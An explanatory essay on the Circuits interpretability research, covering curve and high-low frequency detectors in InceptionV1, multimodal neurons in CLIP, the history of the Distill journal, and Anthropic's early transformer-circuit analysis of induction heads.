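We can add a second grid, from an early detector of cups (curves like ∪), with −2 at the same five positions and 0 elsewhere. If the image shows a wavy texture, the arch detector may be active at all five positions and the cup detector at three of them. The total is then 10 − 6 − 3 = 1, compared with 7 for the arch alone. The negative weights help make the neuron respond less to a busy pattern than to a single clean curve. If we rotate both grids 90 degrees clockwise and use early detectors rotated by the same amount, we get a detector for curves that bulge to the right.

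The published grids are slightly simplified. InceptionV1 first combines its many channels into a smaller number and then applies the 5×5 weights. The researchers multiplied the weights of the two steps together, which leaves out a ReLU between them. They also found many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand.

The weights leading out of the curve detectors are also evidence that these neurons detect curves, because later neurons use their output to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

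The last and most demanding test was to build curve detectors by hand. In his 2020 talk, Olah described a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The program built edge detectors, combined them into detectors of lines and small curves, and then built detectors of larger curves from those. In *Curve Circuits*, the group tested the hand-built detectors on drawn curves with different radii and orientations, and found that their responses approximated those of InceptionV1's own neurons.

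This is strong evidence, because a vague or mistaken explanation would be hard to turn into working weights. However, the match was only approximate, and the hand-built version could not handle varied colours and textures as the original does. The test shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, but it can't rule out that the original neurons also do something else, perhaps through the small weights that nobody had explained.

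### Texture boundaries, dog heads and symmetry

Curve detectors were fairly predictable, and neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen neurons in layer 3a that nobody on the team had expected. They respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail (high frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low frequency). A hummingbird's feathers in front of an out-of-focus background would activate them.

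The researchers found from the weights that all fifteen neurons use the same two groups of neurons from the previous layer. One group responds to fine detail in any orientation and the other to smooth areas. Each of the fifteen has positive weights for the fine-detail group on one side of the patch and for the smooth-area group on the opposite side, and negative weights for each group on the side where the other's are positive. Rotating this arrangement gives a detector for another orientation.

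Later neurons use the output of high-low frequency detectors mainly to find the edges of objects, often regardless of which side is detailed. Of the 20 neurons in 3b with the largest weights from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. The detectors also respond to changes in texture within an object, so they aren't boundary detectors themselves.

The dog-head circuit is deeper in the network. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 does something more sophisticated than detecting fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement. Across several layers, one set of neurons detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. Each set suppresses the other, and a later neuron responds to either. The weights also reflect anatomy, so a neuron for a head with a neck responds more strongly when the head is on the correct side.

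Olah and colleagues also found more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways, so those pathways aren't the whole mechanism. But at least one causal test supported the explanation. Olah reported that when the researchers removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right.

Both the curve detectors and the dog-head circuit contain transformed copies of one feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found many more examples, including circle detectors of different sizes, colour detectors for different hues and mirror-image pairs of dog snouts. They called the pattern equivariance. If x is an image, f(x) is the list of activations for a family of neurons, and g is a rotation, then

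f(g · x) = g · f(x)

On the left side of the equation, g rotates the image, and on the right side it moves each activation to the neuron for the new orientation. If ten curve detectors were evenly spaced in orientation, rotating a curve by 36 degrees would move each activation to the next neuron. The equation holds only approximately in InceptionV1, partly because some of the rotated copies are missing.

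Equivariance saves a lot of work, because someone who understands one member of a family mostly understands the others. To test whether it was more than a convenient description, the researchers trained a network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, but it learned detectors for curves, boundaries and parted fur much like those in InceptionV1, which the researchers regarded as a successful prediction. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so only the kinds of features the network learned count as evidence.

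Two other articles looked at patterns across whole layers. InceptionV1 splits some of its layers into parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Distill's summary of *Branch Specialization* reports that the neurons in each branch form coherent groups. For example, most of the curve detectors in layer 3b are in its 5×5 branch. *Weight Banding*, by Petrov and colleagues, investigated why the weights in the final layer of common image networks form horizontal bands. These patterns show that networks have some organization at a larger scale than small circuits.

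### Neurons for pictures and words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons that respond to concepts much more abstract than visible features such as curves and dog snouts. They examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions, and found neurons in its image-processing part that respond to a concept both as a picture and as a written word.

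Olah gave several examples in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). One neuron responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to an image of the name. Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". A neuron for mental health responds to anxious faces, words such as "depression" and the names of medicines. Neuroscientists had reported similar cells in people, including one that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her name.

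About 5% of CLIP's last layer concerned geography, which Olah said he would never have predicted. He took this as a reason to look at what is in a network before deciding what to search for. The group also found neurons for pregnancy, parenthood and religion, so developers who tested CLIP for bias only by race and gender could miss other kinds. Olah doubted that removing such neurons was the right solution. A neuron that responds to offensive images, for instance, might help the model match those images with captions that object to them.

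If CLIP treats a written word much like a picture of what the word names, a label should be able to cause it to misclassify an object. The researchers put a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Olah didn't think this was necessarily a serious safety problem and suspected there might be an easy fix. He valued the result because an observation about neurons had led to a correct prediction about the model's behaviour.

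The test doesn't show that CLIP mistook the apple for an iPod, because CLIP had to pick one caption from a list, and an apple with "iPod" written on it partly fits both the "apple" and "iPod" captions. Captions that mention both the fruit and the paper label greatly reduce the errors. The neurons also didn't explain everything CLIP can do. CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but Goh and colleagues could not find a neuron for San Francisco or a circuit that identifies it.

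### Do other networks learn the same features?

The multimodal neurons were new, but Olah told Wiblin that the early layers of CLIP looked much like those of other image models. This was further evidence for universality, the claim with the least support in 2020. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four well-known networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, and in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of buildings and scenes. They called this evidence "anecdotal" because they hadn't compared networks systematically.

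Earlier researchers had found that neurons in different networks often have highly correlated activations, but correlated neurons may still detect different features, as a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would. Establishing universality would require showing that several networks contain the same feature and build it with the same pattern of weights.

Schubert and colleagues partly met this standard for high-low frequency detectors. They found the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. They also analysed the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, and again found one component for fine detail and one for smooth areas, arranged on opposite sides. This is better evidence than matching pictures of neurons, though it covers only one simple feature.

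Similarity also fades in later layers. Networks trained on Places365 don't have InceptionV1's many dog detectors, but they do have neurons for the angle a building is seen from. All these networks were convolutional networks or close relatives, trained on photographs, so some similarity is unsurprising. In his 2020 talk, Olah said that networks trained to play Atari games mostly didn't seem to learn meaningful features, and he listed the reason as an open question.

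Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if artificial networks predicted an unknown feature and biologists then found it in a brain, that would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported something similar in mice. The researchers showed each mouse 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the first area of the cortex that processes vision. They trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses, then used the networks to make 20 images for each neuron that were as different from each other as possible but should still activate it strongly.

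For many neurons, the images had two parts. One part could show any piece of a particular texture, usually with fine detail, while the other had to contain a coarser pattern in a fixed position. In natural images that activated these neurons, an object's boundary often fell between the two parts. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, said in the Bernstein Network's *How mice see* (2026) that the neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, which help separate an object from its background.

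The pattern could have been an artifact of the artificial networks, so the researchers showed the images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons again. Across 500 neurons with especially varied images, responses averaged about 75% of each neuron's response to its single best image. This was still strong, though below the models' prediction of at least 85%.

The mouse neurons need a specific pattern on their low-frequency side, while the similar neurons in InceptionV1 accept many smooth areas there. Ding and colleagues were looking for any changes to an image that leave a neuron's response strong, not testing the Clarity team's prediction, which makes it less likely that they found the pattern because they wanted to. But the two groups weren't completely separate, since Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the mouse study, had advised the Clarity team on connections with neuroscience.

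The mouse result makes universality considerably more plausible for early vision. Nobody has comparable evidence for circuits like the one that detects dog heads. The differences between networks also suggest that the strongest form of the universality claim is false.

### Were the examples hand-picked?

The articles present unusually tidy examples, and Olah and colleagues said they chose some for their simplicity. To explain how early curve detectors connect to later ones, they picked four with clean weights and even spacing. That is reasonable for teaching, but readers can't use those examples to estimate how tidy an average circuit is.

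The group's best answer was its catalogue, an article that sorted all the neurons in the first five layers into families. The discovery of high-low frequency detectors also suggests that the researchers weren't just finding what they expected. But the catalogue covers neurons rather than circuits, and it stops before the later layers, where the group understood far fewer neurons.

Gorton examined one of the neurons that the group had failed to categorize. A sparse autoencoder split it into several features, including detectors for brightness changes and colour contrasts. At least some of the uncategorized neurons therefore had understandable parts, though Gorton's examples were selected too.

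Olah thought a few thorough case studies were worth having anyway. A respected colleague had told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit", and he wanted results solid enough to persuade such skeptics that a network could be understood at all. Curve detectors serve that purpose well because one good example refutes the view that no part of a network is understandable, though it can't establish that most parts are.

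### Would the method scale?

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They argued that this was a misleading guide to how long neurons take to understand, because anyone can learn the basics of a neuron family within seconds from its visualizations and photographs. That is true, but a quick look doesn't provide the evidence from weights and hand-built circuits that made their account of the curve detectors convincing.

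When Olah conceded that scale was the main weakness of the circuits approach, he had in mind the curve circuit, which has about 50,000 parameters. A language model with 200 billion parameters would be 4 million times as large.

In one reply, he supported his guess that better networks are easier to understand by citing work by Jacob Hilton, in which networks trained on more varied data learned more interpretable features. The later experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues are evidence against his guess.

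Olah also hoped that recurring patterns would reduce the work. In the 50,000-parameter curve circuit, equivariance reduced it by a factor of about 50, leaving the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters to understand. The same reduction in the language model would leave 4 billion. Because the curve circuit had already benefited from one such pattern, he would have needed to find many more to close the gap.

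Olah put more hope in larger structures, such as the specialized branches. Researchers might find the part of a model involved in social reasoning and study only that part in detail, perhaps to check whether the model was manipulating people, much as a doctor who suspects heart disease doesn't need to examine every cell in the foot. Small circuits would then be a basis for checking broader claims. The plan was sensible, but as of 2021 nobody had found such a part in a large language model.

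Olah thought that if all else failed, society might pay a thousand people to audit an important network, as it already pays many people to look for security flaws in software. Others suggested having AI systems analyse the circuits. Olah considered that a good fallback, but preferred that people understand networks themselves and worried about combining two sets of immature ideas.

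## What was different about publishing in Distill, and why did the journal stop?

The Clarity team published the Circuits articles in Distill, an online journal that Olah and Shan Carter founded while working at Google Brain. They wanted researchers to get academic credit for explaining things well. After about five years, the editors decided that a journal had been the wrong way to do this.

### Research debt

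*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares learning a field to climbing a mountain. Each researcher who reaches the top adds a stone, so the next one has further to climb. Olah and Carter thought much of the climb was unnecessary, though people tend to treat it as a rite of passage. Researchers could build staircases by writing really good tutorials, reviews and textbooks. Programmers use "technical debt" to describe the extra work that hurried code creates later. Research debt similarly builds up when someone publishes an idea without fully digesting it, and everyone who comes later has to do that work.

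The argument depends on who pays for an explanation. The writer pays once, but each reader pays separately. If the writer spends a hours and each of N readers spends b hours, the total is

a + bN

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours writing up a result, and 200 people each need 5 hours to understand it. That takes 20 + 1,000 = 1,020 hours in total. If another 100 hours of writing cut the reading time to 3 hours each, the total would fall to 120 + 600 = 720. Olah's blog posts averaged more than 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would add up to about 28 hours.

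The time it takes to write and read explanations also limits the size of a field. If researchers all want to follow each other's work, each has to write one explanation and read one from every colleague. Someone with 200 hours a year for both, who spends 20 hours writing and 3 hours reading each colleague's work, can keep up with 60 colleagues. If everyone spends 80 hours writing and this cuts the reading time to 1 hour per colleague, the number rises to 120. When a field grows past the limit, people specialize and the field fragments.

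Olah and Carter had no measurements of a or b, and whether more writing is worthwhile depends on the numbers. In the first example, the extra 100 hours would be a waste if only ten people read the result, because they would save a total of 20 hours.

They also argued that explaining an idea well often means changing it, which can take as much understanding as discovering it did. So researchers couldn't leave the job to non-experts, or to one textbook author for a whole field. They thought researchers avoid the work mainly because it takes time away from getting results and doesn't count as a research contribution, rather than because they want to look clever. Many people wanted to do it but had no career path. This diagnosis came from their own experience, and Distill became a test of it.

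Their word for the remedy, "distillation", caught on among AI safety researchers. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, has a topic page for such work, and Raemon's *Distillation & Pedagogy* quotes the essay there.

The problem also affected Olah personally. His blog articles had more than two million reads, and some university courses used them. But in a post explaining his move to Distill, Olah (2017) wrote that his work often felt illegitimate because his main strength was explaining other people's discoveries. He also thought that a personal blog is a poor place to collaborate because its owner gets too much of the credit. He put $25,000 of his own money towards a prize for good explanations.

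### A journal in every respect but the format

Distill's own pages indicate that its first articles came out in September 2016. *Information for Archivists & Librarians* lists the first issue as Volume 1, Issue 9, with the issue number matching the month, and the home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, gives the journal's dates as 2016 to 2021. The formal announcement came in March 2017, and the editors later explained that they had run Distill informally for several months before launching it as a journal. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) instead gives 2018 as the starting year.

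*Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning* (Carter and Olah, 2017) announced a journal, prizes and a set of tools for making interactive articles on launch day, 20 March 2017, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and others. Nielsen (2017), a member of the steering committee, said he hoped readers would eventually be able to change a model inside an article and test their own hypotheses on it.

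To earn academic credit, Distill copied the conventions of ordinary journals. It had peer review and an official serial number, and its articles had permanent identifiers and appeared in Google Scholar. The editors also refused work that was substantially the same as something published elsewhere. Researchers who did unusual work often had to write a conventional paper alongside it to get credit, and the editors didn't want people to see Distill as the blog post that came with the real paper.

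### What an article contained

*Zoom In*, the first Circuits article, is a good example of the form. Olah and colleagues put pictures of neurons and weights next to the paragraphs that discuss them, and moved side points into footnotes. Some footnotes are important, such as the one where they acknowledge the dog-head circuit's more direct connections. Readers who skip the footnotes will think the network is tidier than it is.

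A glossary of 13 entries follows the essay. It was useful because the group had given special meanings to ordinary words such as "family" and "circuit". The contribution statement comes next, and later articles made theirs more detailed. The statement in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* records who wrote the code for particular experiments and who designed which figures, which a list of authors would not show.

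The acknowledgements in *Zoom In* also mention that in 2019 the neuroscientist Brian Wandell had pressed the group about not using tuning curves, which plot how a neuron's response changes as one property of the image changes. The article on curve detectors, published a few months after *Zoom In*, relies on these curves.

Distill published all its articles under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the text and diagrams with credit. The code in the public repository for *Research Debt* has a separate open licence. The articles' source files are on GitHub, a website where people share and discuss code, so anyone can report a mistake or see how an article has changed since publication.

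*Curve Detectors* has an interactive figure in which readers can click to switch between photographs that activated a neuron and images of what the previous layer contributed. They can use it to look for the faint curves that Cammarata missed when labelling. For *Curve Circuits*, he built software that let readers reproduce the figures in Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser.

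*Distill Update 2018* reported that more than 6,000 readers had opened the notebooks (web pages of runnable code) that came with several articles. That was about 3% of those articles' viewers. Most readers evidently just read, though 6,000 people is still a lot for the code behind a few research articles.

Building interactive diagrams could also help authors understand their subject. The editors' best example was *Why Momentum Really Works*, Gabriel Goh's article on a standard technique for speeding up optimization. While turning his mental picture into a working diagram, Goh found that momentum had an effect he hadn't expected.

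Reviewers wrote their comments on GitHub, and the comments became public when the article was published. They judged the quality of the explanation as well as the science. Readers could raise problems after publication, and if the authors ignored a serious one, the journal could display it in the article's margin. All of this took a lot of work. Distill warned in its guide for authors that a good article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

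### Threads and the open Slack channel

Few people would put that much work into an article about one small family of neurons. The editors had also worried in 2018 that their standards encouraged authors to hold back early results. In 2020 they tried a new format, the thread, which they compared to a cross between a Twitter thread, a workshop and a book of essays. Distill's page for the Circuits thread invited short articles on single circuits or groups of features, with a note that readers should treat them as early, exploratory research. The editors planned to try two threads before deciding whether the format was good.

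Authors worked openly in the #circuits channel on the journal's Slack. Anyone could join, suggest an article or ask for a small project. Authors already in the thread decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. This was probably faster than ordinary review, but it left most decisions to Olah's group.

The editors had also promised to publish critical commentary by experts in neighbouring fields between the articles. The thread's page lists nine articles and no separate commentary. Outsiders did criticize drafts, but the finished articles mostly contain only a line of thanks, so readers can't tell what the objections were or whether the authors answered them well.

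By January 2021 the Slack had more than 600 members, but far fewer are mentioned in the articles. Vincent Tjeng, who took part in #circuits, commented on drafts of at least four articles. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues thank him and Daniel Filan for pointing out passages that were hard to follow, and Smitty van Bodegom for tracking down a subtle browser bug.

Stefan Sietzen came closest to the role the organizers had imagined. He gave detailed feedback in the channel on *Zoom In* and developed many of its ideas further. Olah and colleagues looked forward to publishing his work in the thread. He later commented on three more drafts, but he isn't listed as one of the thread's authors.

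That list has nine names. Seven of them gave OpenAI as their affiliation on at least one of the articles. The other two, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, co-authored *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), an article on turning a network's weights into readable pictures. Olah had written a notebook for it in TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, and Egan and Lim wrote a version for PyTorch, the main alternative. The thread offered newcomers small, self-contained jobs like this one, although the contribution statement doesn't record how Egan and Lim joined.

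The channel helped the Clarity team get careful readers from outside OpenAI at an early stage. It was much less effective at involving outsiders in the research itself. Apart from that notebook, the contribution statements credit nearly all the experiments, figures and writing to people at OpenAI.

### A Google house journal?

The main public attack on Distill came in June 2018, before the threads. In *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), published in The Scholarly Kitchen, the publishing executive Kent Anderson asked whether Distill was really Google's house journal. He counted 21 Google employees among the 26 people who wrote its first ten articles. Google also owned the web domain. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organization, but Anderson could find no record of such an organization, and nobody answered his emails.

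Anderson also wrongly counted 12 of the 26 authors as editors. He had added up bylines belonging to only three people. Olah had six, Carter had five, and Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor only after his article had appeared, had one. Still, it was fair to object that Olah had co-written six of the ten articles in a journal he edited. Anderson had weaker grounds for suggesting that Google kept quiet about its role to avoid a publisher's legal liabilities, because his evidence was only circumstantial.

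He advised moving Distill out of Google and adding an editorial board and a layer of management. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, replied that people already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publishers were the ones who needed to adapt.

The editors' figures support Downes on readership, though being widely read didn't make the journal independent. By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers and had more than a million readers, and its papers averaged 23 citations. That average would have put it in the top 2% of journals in one standard index, though the editors admitted that the comparison favors journals that publish few papers.

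That August, the editors adopted a procedure for choosing an outside "acting editor" whenever an editor had a conflict of interest. They hoped such conflicts would become less of a problem as the team grew. The editors were already overstretched, and the Distill prize was more than seven months late. They had received 59 entries, some of them entire lecture series, and had no good way to judge them.

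### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 Distill's editors announced a one-year break, which became indefinite. Olah, Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the statement, *Distill Hiatus* (2021). The idea behind the journal was that institutions would take unusual work more seriously if a proper journal published it, but the editors no longer believed this. They now thought that liberal institutions would respect a good article wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones wouldn't change their minds because of Distill.

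The editors also no longer thought that authors were mainly held back by having nowhere to publish. They thought the larger obstacles were the amount of work such articles took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required. The editors had no survey of hiring committees to support these views, but their judgment carries some weight because they were giving up a theory they had spent years on and had seen more attempts at such articles than almost anyone.

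The formula from *Research Debt* helps explain why so few people did the work. Suppose authors and editors together spend 150 hours on an article that has 50,000 readers. If their work saves each reader 11 seconds, it saves more time than it took. But that benefit goes to the readers rather than the authors and editors, and Distill's editors were unpaid volunteers with full-time research jobs.

Mentoring took up much of the editors' time. They spent more than 50 hours on some of the early submissions, helping with diagrams, writing style and structure, which was about as much effort as writing a short article. They dropped the formal mentoring policy in 2018, but every article still needed a lot of work. A journal was also a bad way to organize this help, because advice is most useful at the start of a project, and authors had already settled the foundations of their articles by the time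 they submitted them.

The mentors also had to decide whether to publish, so an editor might spend weeks championing an author's article and then have to reject it. If the editor had helped enough to deserve co-authorship, accepting the credit meant that someone else had to decide, and that Distill would be publishing yet another article by one of its editors.

Publishing the editors' own articles had become a problem because it could look corrupt. Few people both wanted to make interactive articles and knew how, so the editors wrote many of them, and the journal sometimes recruited its authors as editors. To avoid that appearance, the editors had held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value.

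Anderson had seen the same conflict and thought Distill needed to become more like a traditional journal. The editors instead thought the conflict arose because Distill was a journal at all, since nobody minds when researchers publish their work on their own website.

Several of Distill's volunteers had burned out. The editors blamed this partly on conflicting goals and partly on standards they could never quite meet. Reviews had become slower and more like those of any other journal. The editors worried that a half-hearted Distill would discourage other people from starting something better, and that admirers would copy a model its own editors couldn't sustain. They considered handing the journal over, but chose to preserve its odd character. Papers already under review went ahead, and the last issue is dated September 2021.

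### Was self-publication a better answer?

The editors still thought Distill had done a lot of good, but they credited its mentoring, their own articles, and the neutral place it gave people from different institutions to publish together, rather than its status as a journal. They came to think a standalone website could provide that neutral place. The researcher David Ha and his collaborators had already published articles this way using Distill's free template.

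Distill's editors recommended self-publication for most research. They admitted that journal review can catch errors, save readers from bad papers and give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere, but doubted that it does these things efficiently. Most papers have only a handful of readers, often the same researchers whom journals ask to review them. The editors wanted to concentrate review on important or disputed papers. When Distill published a community discussion of a much-debated paper, they found that reviewers put in far more effort when they thought their comments mattered and would count as scientific work.

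The editors also praised informal review, in which authors ask colleagues for comments before publishing. It is often quicker and more helpful, because the authors want to publish soon and the reviewers are helping someone they know. But it favors authors with contacts. Olah could get comments from neuroscientists and from researchers at half a dozen institutions, which a student with no contacts can't do. The editors said they wanted better ways to support junior researchers, but didn't propose a specific one. Informal review also gives outsiders no sign that anyone independent has checked the work, which is a serious problem when the authors are studying their own company's models. Olah's later team at Anthropic published on its own website anyway.

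Others in AI safety have since proposed a formal journal. *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* accepts that preprint servers and forums avoid many of the problems of journals, but argues that they generally give up quality certification and institutional legitimacy, and that trends and hype can decide which papers get attention. The organizers plan to keep the journal small and fast, and they list compensation among the things a journal can offer. If that means paying reviewers and editors, it would address the burnout at Distill more directly than self-publication does, though a good explanation would still take as many hours to produce.

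## How did the work move to Anthropic and from images to language?

Olah left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, where he and a mostly new group of colleagues applied the circuits approach to language models. They had to rethink much of it because language models rely on attention heads, a component that InceptionV1 doesn't have.

### Who left and who stayed

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a project that would probably focus more on research than on products. It did not name the colleagues or mention interpretability. Olah announced his departure separately. Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell also left around that time. They, Olah and Amodei all co-authored Anthropic's first paper on circuits in language models, *A Mathematical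 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The Clarity team didn't move as a group. Olah is the only one of *Zoom In*'s six authors who also co-wrote either of Anthropic's first two circuits papers. Cammarata stayed at OpenAI. Gabriel Goh was the first author of the article on multimodal neurons, which appeared after Olah had left. Elhage and colleagues thanked Cammarata and Goh for comments and conversations, so the researchers evidently stayed in touch.

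Cammarata had left OpenAI by August 2024, when Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, quoted him praising Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. He later joined Goodfire and was the first author of a company post from May 2025, linked from *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. That announcement lists Anthropic among Goodfire's investors. Neither announcement gives a date for his moves. Shan Carter was an author of Anthropic interpretability papers by 2025. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's first papers record what Goh, Ludwig Schubert and Michael Petrov did next.

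Olah's main collaborators at Anthropic were Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson. The company trained its own large language models and let the group study their internals, an arrangement the Clarity team had not needed. Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and most of Anthropic's technical staff worked on the systems for training new models.

### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

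GPT-3 and similar language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then converts the final list at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

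Elhage and colleagues call the list at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through one set of weights and adds its output through another, so the final stream is the original list plus everything the layers have added. A late layer can therefore use what a much earlier one added. Multiplying the early layer's output weights by the late layer's input weights gives the "virtual weights" between them.

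The Clarity team had relied on features lining up with single neurons, which InceptionV1 encourages because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream. Someone could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single number in it to mean something. The stream is also crowded, because a layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. After 25 layers, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has numbers.

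Those neurons sit in MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. Attention layers contain heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes from the text how much information to take from each earlier token, whereas a convolution's weights are tied to fixed relative positions.

Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting MLP neurons, which they called a major weakness of their work. They therefore trained and studied small attention-only models with zero, one and two layers. By contrast, GPT-3 has 96 layers, and MLP layers, which these models lacked, hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

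### Where a head attends and what it copies

Let xⱼ be the residual stream at position j. Each head has four matrices of weights, Q, K, V and O. At the current position i the head computes a query, Q xᵢ, and at every position j up to i it computes a key, K xⱼ. Multiplying a query and a key entry by entry and adding the products gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that sum to 1:

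A(i, j) = softmax over j of (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ)

The head then adds this to the stream at position i:

h(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · O V xⱼ

Q and K appear only in the first formula, and V and O only in the second, so a researcher can study the two pairs separately. The product of Q and K, which Elhage and colleagues call the query-key circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to. The product of O and V, the output-value circuit, determines what effect a token has once the head attends to it. If we run the model once, save all the attention shares, and run it again with those shares fixed, the logits become a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens. Elhage and colleagues' contribution was to use this algebra to read a model's weights; they didn't present the algebra itself as new.

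The simplest case has no attention layers at all. Write the current token as tᵢ, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Let E be the matrix that turns tokens into the stream and U the matrix that turns the stream into logits. The output is then

logits(i) = U E tᵢ

The model can use only the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

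With one attention layer, the stream is E tᵢ plus the output of every head. Multiplying by U and expanding the product gives

logits(i) = U E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · U Oₕ Vₕ E tⱼ

Each term is a complete path from a token to the output. The first path bypasses the heads, and each of the others goes through one head h. The paths add up, so we can examine them one at a time. The weights are also much easier to read in this form, because U Oₕ Vₕ E has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One entry might be how much attending to "Ralph" raises the logit of "Ralph".

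Elhage and colleagues looked for the largest entries and found patterns they called skip-trigrams, which involve an earlier token, the current token and the next one. If "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", the model makes "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset". Most heads mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token made that token more likely to come next. By one summary measure, ten of the 12 heads did this. The measure uses the eigenvalues of U Oₕ Vₕ E, whose sum equals the total effect of all tokens on their own logits. The measure is imperfect because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

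The formula also predicts a particular kind of mistake. Suppose a head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It gives "keep" an attention share of 0.8 whether the current token is "in" or "at", and attending fully to "keep" adds 3 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". After "in", both words gain 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The head therefore promotes "keep in bay" as much as "keep in mind", because its output-value circuit has no access to the current token. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights.

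Elhage and colleagues were careful about claiming that they fully understood even this model. No hidden algorithm remains, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each of the large matrices has 2.5 billion entries, more than anyone can hold in their head. They compared their understanding to knowing how to query a large database.

### The induction head, token by token

Heads in a second layer read a stream that the first layer's heads have already changed. What a first-layer head wrote can affect a second-layer head's queries, keys or values. If it affects the values, the pair acts like one extra head and adds a longer path to the formula:

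Σⱼ (A₂A₁)(i, j) · U O₂V₂ O₁V₁ E tⱼ

with one such term for every pair of heads, one from each layer. To measure these terms, Elhage and colleagues froze the attention shares and ran the model repeatedly, cutting off paths beyond a chosen length. The longer paths contributed little in the two-layer model they analysed. The important effect was on the keys, where it produced a mechanism that Olah had discovered and that they named the induction head.

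An induction head continues a repeated sequence. An example is the token sequence START, lamp, river, seven, lamp, river, where START is a special token that opens every text. A first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it into the current position. The stream at the first "river" now also contains the information that the previous token was "lamp", and the stream at "seven" contains the information that the previous token was "river".

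The induction head, in the second layer, builds its keys from this copied information. Its score for attending from position i to position j includes the term

tᵢᵀ · (Eᵀ Q₂ᵀ K₂ O₁ V₁ E) · tⱼ₋₁

which compares the current token with the token *before* position j. When the model reaches the second "lamp", the best match is therefore the first "river", because "lamp" came just before it. The head attends there and copies "river" into its prediction.

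Suppose a match scores 4, START always scores 2, and everything else scores 0. At the second "lamp", the share of attention on the first "river" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + 3), or 84%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Current token | Where the head mostly attends | Share | Token it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven (4th) | START, because "seven" hasn't occurred before | 71% | none |
| lamp (5th) | the first "river" | 84% | river |
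| river (6th) | the first "seven" | 83% | seven |

If full attention would add 5 to a token's logit, "river" gains 0.84 × 5 = 4.2 at the second "lamp". Its probability relative to a token whose logit didn't change rises by a factor of about 67.

A standard one-layer model can't do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the first "river" and the second "lamp" share no information until an earlier layer has copied "lamp" forward. The rule also works for any tokens, including pairs the model never saw in training. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

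Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. If the explanation is correct, the matching matrix and the copying matrix should both have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for every induction head in the model. The researchers had picked these heads because the first layer strongly affected their keys, but they argued that this didn't make the check circular, because a strong effect could just as well have been negative.

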